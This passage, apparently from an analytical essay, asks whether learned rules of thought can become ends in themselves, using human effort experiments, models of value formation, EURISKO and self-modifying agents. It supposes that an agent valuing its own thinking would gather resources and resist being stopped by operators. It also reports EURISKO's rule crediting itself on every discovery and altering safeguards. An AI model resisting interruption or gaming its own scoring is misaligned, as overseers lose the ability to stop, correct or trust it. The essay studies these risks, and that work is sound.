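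The study also provides some evidence about when people stop deliberating. Ballard and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. While rewards were available, the threshold was higher for the well-paid rule, so people gathered more evidence before answering. This was sensible because only accuracy earned rewards. Once the rewards stopped, the threshold no longer differed detectably between rules. People still gathered evidence more efficiently under the rule that had been well paid, but they seem to have stopped taking extra care with it. The evidence that they stopped is limited, because the change in the threshold between the two phases was not significant.

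If people can adjust how much evidence they gather when the reasons for gathering it disappear, then at least some learned settings of deliberation change with circumstances, as a defender of deliberation would hope.

The study might have missed a loss of flexibility for several reasons. Ballard and colleagues say that it may have been too small to detect slight effects, and that lasting habits may take months to form. Participants also had up to two seconds to answer, which may have been long enough to suppress a habit. Ballard and colleagues describe another experiment in which people showed a trained habit only when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. More importantly for the regress argument, the symbol on the screen always indicated which rule to use, so the study couldn't show whether participants would have kept choosing the rewarded rule for themselves.

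The wider evidence for rigid habits in people is also mixed. Tricomi and colleagues found that people failed a devaluation test after extensive training, but Ballard and colleagues point out that extra training did not produce inflexible habits in five later studies by another team. If people can usually override a habit when they have time to think, deliberation offers more protection than the experiments on rats suggest.

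### Stored values and ends

The strongest human evidence for relocation comes from experiments on what comes to mind. In these experiments, deliberation stops an irrelevant cached value from influencing the final choice, but the same value, which would have governed a habitual choice, still influences which options people consider. This is a simpler form of relocation than the regress argument describes, because people need only a cached value for an action and don't have to learn a separate rule about thinking.

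Cached values also seem to have less influence once they are moved to the higher level. In the month experiments, old points slightly changed the odds that a month would come to mind, and people could still choose a good answer if they thought of it. This counts against the strongest reading of step 7, on which deliberation leaves the risk as large as before. But how much someone loses by not thinking of the best option depends on the situation. The loss was a few pence in the experiments and may be much larger for someone who never considers changing careers.

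None of this shows that a means became an end. If people had come to value the high-scoring months for their own sake, some should have picked those months even when doing so reduced their bonus. The old points had no detectable effect on their choices, which is mild evidence against terminalization in this setting. The evidence is only mild because participants had known the values for less than an hour, whereas someone who comes to care only about money may have been pursuing it for decades.

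Over a longer period, it could be difficult to tell whether someone has acquired a new end or is failing to think of an option. A man who spends every free evening on work may value work for its own sake, or he may still want a good life but think only of work when he wonders what to do. He would behave the same way in both cases, and he might give sincere reasons for each evening's plan.

Suggesting a concert that he would enjoy and that would not harm his career could help to separate the two possibilities. If he goes, concerts probably hadn't come to mind. If he turns it down, accepts that the extra work will bring him nothing else he wants, and rearranges his other commitments to protect that work, then work looks much more like an end. The results of Morris and colleagues suggest that people trained only briefly would take the better option once they saw it. Training people for months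 and then offering them such an option would better test whether stored values turn into ends.

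## Can a cached way of thinking become an end in itself?

Step 6 of the regress argument is that cached procedures can terminalize. For a procedure that governs thinking, this is a stronger claim than that it outlives its usefulness. A meta-heuristic should count as terminalized only if four things hold:

- The agent learned the rule because following it led to something the agent wanted.
- Following the rule no longer leads there.
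- The agent can tell that it no longer does.
- The agent still chooses to follow the rule, even at the expense of other things it wants.

Without the first condition, an instruction hard-wired by an engineer could count, even though it was never the agent's own means to an end. Without the third, any outdated belief would count. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because a rule can keep operating without any real choice, as when an overtrained rat automatically presses a lever when it sees one.

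### A devaluation test for rules of thought

Suppose that when the only dock was in the basement, the delivery robot's rule "think about charging first" took 4 seconds per trip and saved 60 on average. After the refit, it still takes 4 seconds but saves nothing. The engineers update the robot's map and confirm that the robot now correctly predicts that thinking about charging will not improve any route. As in the tests on rats, they withhold the results of its deliveries for a while.

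Before the shift starts, they let the robot choose between two planning programs that differ only in whether they consider charging first. If the rule is a reflex that a new job sets off, the robot should pick the faster program, because no job has arrived yet. If it picks the slower one while correctly predicting that this will mean fewer deliveries, thinking about charging looks more like something it values. (A robot that cannot compare programs can have a stubborn habit, but this test could not show that it has anything more.)

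The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose an agent gains b(t) from the t-th second of thought, each second uses up c, and the agent also places a worth k on thinking for its own sake. It stops when

b(t) + k = c.

Suppose b(t) = 12/t and c = 2. An agent with no taste for thinking stops after 6 seconds. With k = 1 it stops after 12, with k = 1.5 after 24, and with k = 2 it never stops. An agent that has no taste for thinking but overestimates the benefit as 24/t also stops after 12 seconds, so how long it deliberates does not distinguish it from an agent with k = 1.

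Removing the benefit of thinking, and making sure the agent knows it is gone, can distinguish an agent with a taste for thinking from one without, but only if the penalty for thinking, c, is low enough. At c = 2, both agents stop immediately, so the test fails to detect the taste. At c = 0.5, only the agent with the taste keeps thinking. Testers should therefore vary c, because the value at which an agent stops thinking measures how strong its taste is.

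*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment at the object level, in which a language model moves around a grid towards a goal. In one version, the model needs a key to open a door in its way, and it handles this reliably. In another, there is a key but no door, and the useless key still systematically influences what the model does. This falls short of terminalization, since the model may have taken the key to be relevant, and the key is an object rather than a way of thinking. The closest experiments on thinking itself are on people.

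### Learned industriousness

Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, proposed that when effort repeatedly precedes reward, the sensation of effort becomes somewhat rewarding in itself, much as a sound that regularly precedes food does. Since different tasks produce similar sensations of effort, the change should carry over from one task to another, even from physical to mental work. Psychologists had long held to a "law of least effort", which says that an animal learns to take the less laborious of two equally rewarding courses of action. Eisenberger pointed out that animals outside the laboratory seldom face such a choice, because more work usually brings more reward.

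This is a plausible mechanism for step 6. The stored value attaches to how hard thinking feels, not to any particular conclusion or outcome.

In one experiment, students solved complex anagrams. Each student in a comparison group had the same sequence of successes and failures as one of these students, but succeeded on simple anagrams and failed on impossible ones. The students who had succeeded through hard thinking later persisted longer at unsolvable visual puzzles. In another experiment, rats that had run back and forth five times for each food reward became more willing to press a heavy lever for two pellets rather than a light one for a single pellet. The change lasted through all 12 test sessions.

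None of this meets the four conditions. The students did not know that the puzzles were impossible, and the heavy lever delivered more food. In Eisenberger's theory, moreover, rewarding effort makes it less aversive, which is different from making it attractive. In the formula above, lowering c from 2 to 1 has the same effect on when an agent stops as raising k from 0 to 1. To show that an agent values thinking for its own sake, an experimenter has to remove every other reason for thinking and see whether the agent still seeks it out.

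### Choosing harder problems for no reward

*Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) came much closer to doing this. In the laboratory experiment, 121 students first spent about 15 minutes on a memory task. They watched a series of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. After each block they received between 1 and 60 cents. Half the students were paid more for harder blocks and, within each level of difficulty, for greater effort. The other students received random amounts. The researchers inferred effort mainly from how quickly the heart began pumping blood after each electrical signal to contract.

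Everyone then did 50 addition problems and could choose among five difficulty levels. At level 1 they added four numbers between 1 and 3, and at level 5 four numbers between 7 and 35. They knew they would receive no money or feedback. The experimenter also told them, falsely, that nobody could see their screens, to give them less reason to show off. The researchers excluded seven students who suspected that someone was watching and one who still expected to be paid.

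The students who had earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, against 2.87 for the others. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for how good the students thought they were at maths (p = 0.029), but not without the adjustment (p = 0.055).

Clay and colleagues then ran five online experiments with 1,457 people in total. They could not measure heartbeats over the internet, so they based rewards only on the difficulty of each block. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations (d), adjusted for people's confidence in maths.

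| Experiment | Participants | d | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 228 | 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.49 | 0.083 |
| 2b | 255 | 0.04 | −0.21 to 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 2c | 241 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.54 | 0.026 |
| 2d | 233 | 0.21 | −0.04 to 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 2e | 500 | 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.46 | 0.001 |
| All five | 1,457 | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.33 | < 0.0001 |

Only two of the five experiments had statistically significant results, but the first four had fewer than the 296 participants the researchers had calculated they needed. Taken together, the experiments make it likely that the difference is real but small. With d = 0.22, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person paid for effort would prefer harder problems than the other person about 56% of the time.

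These people had learned that hard mental work paid, and they still chose more of it when they knew it no longer did. That satisfies most of the definition. However, they gave up only effort by choosing harder problems. A stricter experiment would pay people a few cents for each easy problem and measure how much money they gave up to do hard ones.

They also may not have acquired a rule about how much to think. In the laboratory experiment, the two groups put in about the same physical effort on problems of a given difficulty, and in all the experiments they were about equally accurate. The rewards influenced which problems people chose, but there is no sign that people thought harder about a problem once they had chosen it.

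### Do people come to enjoy the effort?

People can want something without liking it, so they might seek out effort without enjoying it. Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, looked for signs of enjoyment in 194 people who had gone through similar training. This time the control group received the same total rewards as the others, but spread randomly across the blocks. Everyone then did 20 easy and 20 hard addition problems for no reward, while electrodes recorded the activity of one muscle used in smiling and another used in frowning.

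The group that had earned money for effort showed no more smiling than the control group before or during the problems. After hard problems, however, activity in the smiling muscle was higher than in the control group by about 12% of its resting level. Kraus and colleagues suggest that this is because the money in training always came after a block was over, so participants came to find it rewarding to have made an effort rather than to be making one.

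But the groups did not differ in their ratings of how much they wanted to do the problems or how much they had liked solving them, and the statistical evidence for no difference was strong. The smiles could also reflect relief that something unpleasant was over. Kraus and colleagues report that people in the trained group who smiled more after hard problems gave higher ratings of liking, whereas relief should have gone with lower ones. But there was no significant sign that the same person liked a particular hard problem more when they smiled more after it, so relief remains a possibility.

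### Other explanations for the preference

Many people choose effort for ordinary reasons. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept choosing an effortful number-sorting task when it earned them nothing extra. Some said afterwards that they found it interesting, disliked waiting with nothing to do or wanted to stay in practice. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, note that people may take on a harder task because an easy one is boring. Boredom alone can't explain the results of Clay and colleagues, because they assigned people to groups at random and the maths was equally dull for both groups. But if training merely made effort less unpleasant, boredom could still have been people's reason for choosing it.

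Another difficulty is that people in the control groups, who receive random rewards, may learn that effort is pointless. Part of the difference would then come from the control group avoiding hard problems. Kraus and colleagues mention a study that compared rewards for effort with rewards for performance and found a similar but weaker effect. *Investigating the Effect of Rewarding Effort on Delayed Gratification* (Oberhollenzer, 2026), a master's thesis with 146 students, made the same comparison and found no reliable difference in physical signs of effort during the unrewarded maths. This is weak evidence against the effect, since Clay and colleagues found a difference in which problems people chose, not in their effort at a given level.

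Clay and colleagues acknowledge that people may have learned to associate money with difficult tasks rather than with effort itself. In the training, the hardest blocks paid 40 to 60 cents and the easiest 1 to 5, so a label such as "Level 5" might have become attractive by association. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* explains that a cue linked to reward can bias actions even when nothing connects the action to the reward. Such a bias would be a cached value that outlives its purpose, but it would attach to a type of task rather than to effort itself.

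The rewards may also have signaled that the researchers valued effort. In *Practice what you preach*, 80 children aged four and five heard an adult talk about the importance of effort and then received rewards either for effort or for performance. Those whose rewards matched what the adult had said persisted longer, including at a new task. Adults paid for trying hard might likewise conclude that the researchers approve of it. *Breaking Procrastination Down* suggests that brief rewards may revive associations between effort and reward that people formed long ago. If so, 15 minutes in a laboratory did not create the preference, though years of schooling might have.

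Other attempts to produce the effect have given less clear results. In a related study, Lin and colleagues found limited evidence that people keep choosing harder tasks once the rewards stop, and mixed evidence that the preference extends to an unrelated task. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) re-ran the analysis in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"* and confirmed these main findings.

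This evidence makes it reasonable to think that rewarding mental effort can leave people slightly more willing to make it. It is much less certain that they then value it as an end. The effect is at least in the direction step 6 predicts, unlike the one Ballard and colleagues found, where participants seemed to stop taking extra care over a well-paid mental rule once the pay ended.

### What an agent with a taste for thinking would do

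An artificial agent that came to value a rule of thinking for its own sake would want computation, which sounds harmless compared with wanting money or power. The effects on the world can only be inferred, and they depend on which rule the agent values.

If the robot valued thinking about charging before each trip, it would waste about 13 minutes a day over 200 trips. Once it had thought about charging, it would have no reason to do so again until the next trip. An agent with a taste for thinking longer, by contrast, always has a use for more time and processors, and if it can plan, it has a reason to acquire them or the money to pay for them. The problem gets worse as each second of thinking uses up less. In the earlier example, an agent with k = 1 stops after 12 seconds if each second uses up 2, but never stops if each second uses up 1. Designers could therefore tolerate a weak taste for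 years and then find that the agent no longer stops thinking, even though nothing in the agent has changed.

Interruption matters to such an agent for the same reason. Suppose that k is 1, each second of thought uses up 0.5, and the agent expects to think for another hour. To the agent, that hour is worth 0.5 × 3,600, or 1,800, on top of whatever its conclusions might achieve. If it expects an operator to stop it before that hour begins, it will give up anything worth less than 1,800 to prevent this. An agent that thinks too long out of habit, or because it misjudges the benefit, may be just as slow, but it does not value thinking for its own sake. Reasoning models commonly overthink easy questions, but this alone is not evidence that they have a motive to protect their thinking.

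The human experiments suggest a less dramatic effect on which work an agent chooses. An agent that prefers demanding problems might do the complicated version of a job when the customer needed the simple one, or favour a plan because it leaves more to work out. It would do so openly and might do the work well, so customers could easily mistake the preference for thoroughness.

Cached rules also affect the world by keeping an agent from considering some options, even without terminalization. If the robot has 10 seconds to plan and can simulate five routes per second, spending 4 seconds thinking about charging reduces the number of routes it examines from 50 to 30. It misses those 20 routes whether it values thinking about charging or does it automatically. A defender of the regress argument who worries mainly about neglected options could therefore give up step 6 without weakening their case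 much. The worry that an agent will gather resources or resist interruption for the sake of its way of thinking does depend on step 6.

### How a slight confusion can do great harm

If the tastes that training produces are as weak as the effect in people, they might seem unimportant. The example from Marklund and colleagues, in which an agent waits for a long time in a common state, passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1 and reaches a goal worth M, is a reason for caution. They measure how far a faulty reward function confuses means with ends by a number β between 0 and 1. Leaving aside changes of scale, the faulty reward for each state is

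(1 − β) × (true reward) + β × (value),

where value includes everything the state leads to.

Let M be 1,000 and the average wait 100 steps. The best policy goes round the circuit and earns 999 in 102 steps, or about 9.8 per step. The stepping stone has a true reward of −1, but its value is about 979 higher than the common state's because the agent no longer has to wait. If β is 0.012, the mixture is almost 99% correct, and the faulty reward for the stepping stone is about 10.8, taking the common state's value as zero. By the faulty measure, an agent that stays on the stepping stone collects 10.8 per step, while one that goes round the circuit collects 9.9. The agent therefore stays, which is the worst possible behaviour, and its true reward drops from 9.8 per step to −1.

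This happens because the environment lets the agent reach the rewarding state only rarely, but lets it stay as long as it likes in a state that is promising but unrewarding. Long projects have a similar structure. An agent may finish one only every few months, while it can plan at any time, and planning is very valuable, but only when it leads to a finished project. An agent that received even a little credit for planning itself might do better, by its own measure, to plan indefinitely.

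Marklund and colleagues also explain how such credit could arise by accident. Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, assuming that people prefer the stretch with more reward. But people also care about where a stretch is leading. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. They prove that if people compare single steps in this far-sighted way, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value of each state plus a constant. With longer stretches, it is a mixture of reward and value. It seems possible that people who compare samples of an AI system's reasoning would likewise favour careful planning because it is likely to lead to good results, and so teach the system that planning is good in itself.

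The proof that even a slight confusion leads to the worst possible behaviour covers only the three-state example, though Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely. The proof also concerns reward functions, and a cached rule about when to think is not part of what an agent is trying to maximize. The result would apply to such a rule only if a taste for thinking entered the agent's calculations as k does in the formula for stopping, and the dispute over step 6 is about whether that happens. The example does show that a weak taste for thinking would not necessarily be safe.

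### Values that feel intrinsic but still change

The argument so far has treated a value as either a means or an end, but many human values fit neither description well. An experienced Go player, for example, has a sense of which moves are elegant. The player developed this sense because elegant moves tend to win, but does not work out the chances of winning each time, and may enjoy an elegant move for its own sake, even in a lost game. If those moves started losing, the player would probably come to find different moves elegant.

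A person who sells apple pies only for the money will stop on hearing that pies no longer sell. At the other extreme, someone may keep pursuing a form of status long after it has stopped bringing them anything. The Go player is somewhere in between, and perhaps so is a mathematician who likes to think a problem through from several angles. Hearing that the habit no longer helps would not change such a taste immediately, but a long run of bad results might.

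On this view, a single devaluation test is too crude, because a value that updates only through experience will fail it on the first day but may pass a month later. The speed of updating depends on how much the agent learns from each unrewarded attempt. If a stored value falls by a tenth each time, it loses nine-tenths of its strength after 22 attempts. A robot that makes 200 trips a day could make that many attempts quickly, but someone choosing careers would need a very long time.

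The human data on fading are limited. In the experiments by Clay and colleagues, the preference for harder problems did not weaken over 50 unrewarded problems, and online it grew somewhat stronger. But participants received no feedback, so nothing they experienced counted against the preference. Eisenberger describes a study of patients with depression on a psychiatric ward. Those who had received approval only after completing several chores later spent more time than other patients on an optional card-sorting task. The difference lasted through four sessions, although the time they spent declined.

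If most learned tastes are like the Go player's, step 6 is true only in a weaker form, in which an agent can come to value a way of thinking for itself until experience corrects it. How reassuring this is depends on whether the agent gets that experience. A Go player finds out within hours whether an elegant move was a good one. An agent that thinks for a long time about everything rarely discovers how well it would have done with less thought, just as a robot that always charges first never learns what happens when it sets off at half charge. Its taste for thinking might be open to correction and still last indefinitely, because the agent never produces the evidence that would correct it.

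## Can an agent examine and correct the meta-heuristics it thinks with?

The main reply to the regress argument is that the rule an agent leaves unexamined need not be the same one each time, just as a hospital can always have a doctor on duty at night without the same doctor working every night. An agent could examine one rule while relying on the others, then move on to the next. If that works, step 7 fails, because later deliberation can find the risk at the higher level and remove it.

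For this to succeed, the agent has to examine each rule, notice if it no longer helps, and then want to change it. An agent might examine a rule correctly and still not want to change it. The agent in the earlier example gains 12/t from the t-th second of thought, and stops after 12 seconds instead of 6 because it also values each second of thinking at 1. The last six seconds improve its decisions by 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3, but use up 12, a net loss of 3.7. The agent adds 6 for the thinking itself, so by its own measure it gains 2.3 and keeps the rule. An agent that thought for 12 seconds only because it overestimated the benefit would discover the loss and cut back.

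Self-examination can therefore correct bad habits and false estimates, but it tends to confirm a rule that the agent already values for its own sake. The reply to the regress argument works best if the agent examines each rule before coming to value it that way.

### From heuristics to a single goal

*Value Formation* (Ruthenis, 2022) models in detail how an agent might come to revise its own heuristics. At first the agent has only heuristics, each of which recommends an action in response to some part of the situation. Training kept them because those actions tended to bring reward, but the agent has no record of this. When its surroundings become too varied for fixed responses, training adds a general search, which takes a description of the world and a target and returns actions that would bring the world closer to the target.

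Training could in principle point the search directly at reward. Ruthenis thinks this is unlikely, because training proceeds by small improvements, and bypassing the heuristics would throw away knowledge that the agent has stored nowhere else. Instead, the heuristics steer the search in three ways:

- They shape the problem, as when someone in pain can think only about how to end it.
- They shape the process, as when fear stops someone from considering certain plans.
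- They override the output, as when someone staggers back from a threat regardless of what they had planned.

The delivery robot's 30% rule shapes the process.

The agent then applies the search to its own heuristics. It tracks when each one operates and imagines how that heuristic would respond in other situations. From this it infers what each heuristic tends to bring about, such as winning at chess, and can pursue that result in situations the heuristic never covered.

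Finally, the agent combines the goals it has inferred, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation. If two goals serve a third, the agent adopts the third and stops valuing the first two for their own sake. For example, a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows might conclude that he really values status, and then happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. If the agent finds no common purpose, it weighs the goals by how strongly the original heuristics operated. It can also break a goal back down into parts. Someone whose smoking conflicts with their health might realize that they smoke to relax and to feel cool, and carry a stylish fidget toy instead.

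In this model, the agent can eventually examine and correct any of its heuristics, as the reply to the regress argument requires. But the outcome can depend on the order in which it considers them. For example, someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but lives where there are few real ones, may conclude that they like spiders. If they had met real spiders from the start, they would have considered their fear too, and might have reached a less favorable conclusion.

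Some heuristics also act on the compilation. They might block any line of thought that leads to hating one's friends, or halt the process at a certain point, which is how Ruthenis explains people who stick to moral rules at the expense of consistency. If the agent notices such a heuristic and endorses it, the heuristic becomes a preference about how to think. According to Ruthenis, heuristics that can interfere in this way have more influence on the final goal than those that can't. In this model, then, the heuristics that govern revision are the hardest for the agent to change.

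A commenter on the essay asked why the agent's existing goals would not block compilation, since it could replace them. Ruthenis answered that most goals don't lead the agent to preserve them. For example, an urge to escape death makes the agent search for an escape route without considering whether it will later lose the urge. However, Ruthenis agreed that some people refuse to rethink their values and that compilation can stop at an arbitrary point.

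### If planning is itself learned

In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner propose instead that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that form through reward and operate in particular contexts. When someone's joke makes a friend smile, for instance, the joke-teller's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to telling it, and in time that person has a shard that favours friendship.

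On this theory, people learn to plan in much the same way. A baby who turns round and finds juice becomes more likely to turn round when it believes juice is behind it. Through many such lessons, people develop a crude ability to choose actions by their predicted results. Several shards then influence each plan, some making it more likely and others less.

In comments on Ruthenis's essay, Turner argued that the general search is probably itself a set of heuristics. One might check recent memory for anything relevant to the goal, and another might imagine five possible outcomes and let the shards rank them. Turner also saw no reason why heuristics should lose control to the search, or why a capable agent should pursue a single objective everywhere. Turner saw utility as more like a yardstick for trade-offs in particular contexts.

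If Turner is right, an agent has no neutral method for examining its cached procedures, because the examination consists of more cached procedures. That supports step 5, the claim that deliberation ends in such procedures. But it also makes terminalization less dangerous in one respect. A shard that favoured a useless means would have to compete with all the others and would probably lose whenever the means required a large sacrifice, whereas in an agent with one compiled objective, a mistake in that objective affects everything.

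The two sides also disagree about what an agent gains by making a value explicit. Someone who hates spiders might agree to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. If they don't picture the night in detail, their dislike has no effect until they wake up with a spider on their nose. If "avoid spiders" had been an explicit goal, they could have checked the plan against it beforehand. Defenders of shard theory reply that finding spiders in a plan makes no difference unless something in the person still objects to spiders. They think an explicit goal can make a learned value apply in more situations but can't replace it.

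### How hard should the agent optimize?

Turner and Ruthenis also argued about how hard people search. Ruthenis had defined the search as finding the actions that bring the world as close as possible to a target. Turner objected that people don't search like this. Someone who wants to be holding an ice cream in three hours doesn't look for the plan most likely to succeed, which might be to spend all their money sending friends to different shops.

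Ruthenis replied that the problem given to the search includes how long to think, how closely to track consequences and how hard to optimize. Getting an ice cream calls for little time and many cached shortcuts, while a grave matter calls for detailed planning. Turner then asked what it means to ask "how hard should I optimize?" Ruthenis listed settings such as how good a plan must be before the agent accepts it, how likely it must be to succeed and how well it must withstand surprises. The search should also limit mental effort. Turner doubted that people plan more carefully when lives are at stake, because they often panic, but Ruthenis had meant decisions without time pressure.

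This answer makes the question precise but doesn't explain where the search's settings come from. Suppose the search accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success. If a heuristic supplied the 95% threshold, the agent is relying on a meta-heuristic. If an earlier search chose it, that search had its own threshold.

Ruthenis's model does let the agent reconsider such settings, since at a later stage each search can influence the problems that future searches receive. Today's search could lower tomorrow's threshold to 90%, but it would still use today's threshold to make that change. Ruthenis accepts a similar limit on self-knowledge. People can observe their own thoughts, and can observe themselves doing so, but they never perceive or control the outermost process.

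### Auditing five rules

A small example shows what revision over time can and can't achieve. Suppose the delivery robot has learned five meta-heuristics:

- Think about charging first.
- Drop any route that leaves charge below 30%.
- Stop after simulating fifty routes.
- Plan for twice as long when a job is urgent.
- Each night, audit the rule that took up the most time that day.

To audit a rule, the robot replays the day's jobs in simulation with that rule switched off and the other four still running. If the simulated trips get shorter, it discards the rule.

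Suppose first that only the 30% cut-off is out of date. When the robot audits it, the simulation no longer excludes the quick route that ends beside a new charging pad. The trip takes 12 minutes instead of 31, so the robot discards the cut-off. The other four rules were good enough for the robot to find the fault.

Now suppose that all five rules were formed when the only dock was in the basement, and that they all depend on this still being true. With the cut-off switched off, the robot simulates the quick route, but the other rules lead it to add a 25-minute journey back to the basement to recharge. The quick route now seems to take 37 minutes, worse than 31, so the cut-off passes its audit. The same thing happens when the robot audits any of the other rules. Repeating the audits every night for a year would not help, because the robot judges each rule using four others that contain the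 same error.

The last rule on the list can cause trouble even if the others have nothing in common. Thinking about charging takes 4 seconds per trip, while applying the cut-off and choosing what to audit take a few milliseconds each. If the charging rule is still useful in one old wing of the complex, it passes its audit, takes the most time again the next day, and the robot audits it again. The robot never audits the cut-off, although a single audit would reveal its flaw, or the rule for choosing audits, because both take so little time.

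| Fault | Trip time with all five rules | Trip time in the audit | Does the robot find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cut-off is out of date | 31 minutes | 12 minutes | Yes, if it audits the cut-off |
| All five rules assume a single dock | 31 minutes | 31 minutes, as the quick route seems to take 37 | No |
| The audit rule never selects the cut-off or itself | 31 minutes | No audit takes place | No |

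A fixed rotation would solve the problem of selection. If the robot audits one rule a night in a set order, it audits all five every five nights, including the rule that used to choose which one to audit. The rotation itself is never audited, but an engineer can hard-wire it, so the unaudited part need not be a cached value that could terminalize. The reply therefore has some force against step 7, though a rotation would not correct an assumption that the rules share.

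### Programs that revise their own methods

Computer programs have been revising their own heuristics for decades. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that devised new rules for making discoveries in fields such as number theory and naval fleet design. The program stored its own control procedure in the same form as its other knowledge, so it could inspect and change that procedure.

EURISKO's inspection of its own rules worked well. Each rule had a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a full test of whether it was. EURISKO recorded how long everything took, so it could detect when a rule's quick test was slower than its full test and correct the rule. Lenat reports that this happened many times with rules the program had created. But when EURISKO tried to change its own control code, it always introduced a bug, which Lenat attributes partly to the program's poor knowledge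 of programming.

EURISKO also had a shortcut for choosing what to reconsider. Before starting a task, it re-evaluated the reasons for the task at the top of its list, and moved on to the next one if the rating fell too far. It didn't re-evaluate the lower tasks, on the assumption that doing so would only reduce their ratings. The shortcut saves effort and the assumption may usually be right, but the program can't detect when it's wrong without re-evaluating those tasks.

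A rule for revising rules sometimes selects itself for revision. Forsyth (1984) recounts in *The Expert Systems Phenomenon* that EURISKO found that rules written by people tended to be better than its own, so it created a rule to delete any machine-made rule, and that rule deleted itself first.

Modern systems are much better at changing their own methods. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem very like the regress. Many self-improving systems have a fixed component that modifies the rest, and its design limits how they can improve. Adding another component to improve it "merely shifts the issue upward". The paper instead combines the part that does the task and the part that makes changes into a single program, which can rewrite all of its own code.

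They tested this on predicting whether conferences had accepted AI research papers and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. Each version ran for 100 rounds of modification, and the table gives median scores on new test tasks.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| The part that makes changes stays fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
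| Engineers adapt an earlier self-improving system to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| The part that makes changes can also change itself | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting program scored zero on paper review because it gave answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. The advantage over the system engineers had adapted was not statistically significant. Still, the version that could revise its own way of making changes did significantly better than the version that couldn't. The self-revising version added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. Its improved methods also helped it develop programs for grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, a task it had not trained on.

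This is good evidence that a system can usefully revise meta-level procedures it relies on. But Zhang and colleagues kept the underlying language model and the tests fixed. In the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing which version to modify next, though they report preliminary results from letting the system improve that rule. In the five-rule example, this would be like a robot that can rewrite most of its rules while engineers time its deliveries and choose which version to keep.

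A system may also be able to correct itself but fail to start. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from someone else. The rate of this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. These were errors in answers rather than in rules for thinking, but an agent might likewise be able to fix a meta-heuristic and lack a cue to examine it. Training or an engineer would then have to supply that cue too.

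### Does writing a means down as a goal cure the problem?

Suppose the robot follows Ruthenis's model and tries to work out what its charging habits are for. If it concludes that they serve deliveries, it will again treat charging as a means to deliveries and will stop charging when that no longer helps. But it might instead conclude that it values a full battery, and make that an explicit goal.

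Ruthenis gives a reason to expect the second result at least some of the time. A heuristic's inner workings refer to its immediate target, not to the further goal that made the heuristic useful. For example, good methods for winning at chess are the same whether a player wants money, fame or enjoyment. Similarly, a robot that studies its own charging habits will find that they refer to batteries, not parcels.

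Past experience may not resolve this either. When there was only one dock, full batteries and successful deliveries went together, so the robot's records are consistent with both goals. To tell the goals apart, it needs cases where it met only one, such as a successful trip that began at half charge, but its habits prevent such cases.

Writing down the wrong goal would make things worse. The 30% cut-off only removes routes from consideration, but if staying above 30% were an explicit goal, the planner would work towards it even if that meant fewer deliveries. Compilation would then have finished turning an instrumental value into a terminal one, through the reflection that was supposed to prevent this.

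How often this happens depends on which heuristics the agent treats as clues to its values. Ruthenis considers a heuristic for folding blankets, which seems to be a skill rather than a value. But an agent with many heuristics for winning at chess might reasonably conclude that it values winning, and there is no obvious line between the two cases. Ruthenis accepts that every heuristic counts as a small value, though blanket-folding would have little influence on the outcome. If that is right, an agent that reflects will treat every cached means as an end to some degree. An agent that had kept a record of why it adopted each means, like the note about the laser in the earlier example, would not have to guess whether it was also an end.

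Compilation removes outdated means, but it could also go too far and remove values that an AI system's designers wanted it to keep. The vain man stopped caring about cars in themselves once he decided that they stood for status. Ruthenis worries that an AI system that valued people might similarly decide that it valued them only as an example of something more abstract, and replace them with something else.

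### Correction from outside

Someone outside the agent can supply what the five-rule audit lacks. An engineer who knows about the new charging pads doesn't share the robot's assumption about the basement. The engineer can also examine any rule, including the one that chooses audits, and can judge the robot by its deliveries even if the robot has come to value something else.

EURISKO needed outside help to correct its rules. One of the first rules it created soon had almost the highest possible score. The developers found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO used these scores to judge its rules' worth, so an internal audit based on them would have kept this one. Because the rules could alter any safeguard written into the program, the developers eventually added a small amount of code that the rules could not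 change.

Outside correction doesn't always require a person. An engineer could program the robot to ignore all its rules on one trip in a hundred and take the shortest route on the map. At 200 trips a day, it would do this twice a day, and would soon end up recharging beside a customer's door after 12 minutes. This works because the evidence comes from an actual trip, not a simulation shaped by the robot's rules. Some of these trips might end with a flat battery in a corridor, so the method is only suitable where failed experiments do little harm.

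People who correct an agent have habits and assumptions of their own. Engineers who trained the robot when there was one dock might check its work against the same old map. They may also confuse means with ends in the way Marklund and colleagues describe, and reward careful planning as if it were good in itself.

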